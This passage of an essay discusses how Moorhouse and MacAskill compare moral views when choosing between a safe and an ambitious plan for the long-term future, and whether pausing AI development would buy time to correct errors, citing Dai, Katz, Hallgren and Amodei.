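Moorhouse and MacAskill reject the methods in the first three rows because they depend on the size of the universe. On the linear view, the discoveries of the 1920s about the size of the reachable universe made the best future over a billion times better. If the value of that future must still be set to 1, any choice with fixed stakes, such as whether to save one city, counts for less than a billionth of what it did before. It seems absurd that a discovery about distant galaxies should remove almost all of the linear view's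 influence on such a choice.

They find it more plausible to compare the views in pairs, as in the last row, or to scale each view so that its values vary by the same amount across a typical range of outcomes. Under the second method, they find the safe plan slightly better. The two methods therefore rank the plans differently, and nobody has shown which method is right.

The example also assumes that a common-sense utopia would never become a near-best future. If it did so about 61 per cent of the time, the safe plan would match the ambitious one on the linear view, since 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.61 ≈ 0.6. The better a society is at correcting itself, the stronger the case for reaching a good-enough future first and taking no large gambles on the way.

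### How much time there is for correction

Correction takes time, so the 2026 debate about how fast to develop AI is relevant to whether a good-enough future could be a stage on the way to a better one. MacAskill's ways to keep options open include explicitly temporary commitments and slowing the intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems rapidly improve AI. Tristan Katz, commenting on MacAskill's January essay, thought any hopeful vision of life after superintelligence should come with a warning that the priority is to delay superintelligence until people can make it safe. Another commenter, Jonas Hallgren, replied that delay may not be possible and that people act more readily when they have something good to aim for.

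Dai thinks a pause of several decades, rather than a short delay, is probably necessary to bring at least one risk other than AI takeover down to an acceptable level. For example, people may not know how to treat digital minds well until they understand consciousness, which philosophers have found extremely hard to explain.

In the earlier example, AI systems made 64 per cent of important decisions after six years. If their share doubled every two years instead of every year, this would take 12 years. If people halved the errors every two years, a sixty-fourth of them would remain by then, instead of an eighth. But the extra time helps only if people use it to find and correct errors. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill said that society is handing more and more decisions to AI systems whose character a few companies determine. A pause might do little to correct that character if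 those companies alone still determined it.

If advanced AI would cure diseases as quickly as Amodei hopes, a pause would also lead to deaths that AI could have prevented. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today might accept a delay of a few years to avoid a catastrophe, but not one of several decades to improve the distant future. On a linear view, even a century's delay would be worth it for a small increase in the chance of a near-best future, provided the pause didn't make lock-in or extinction more likely.
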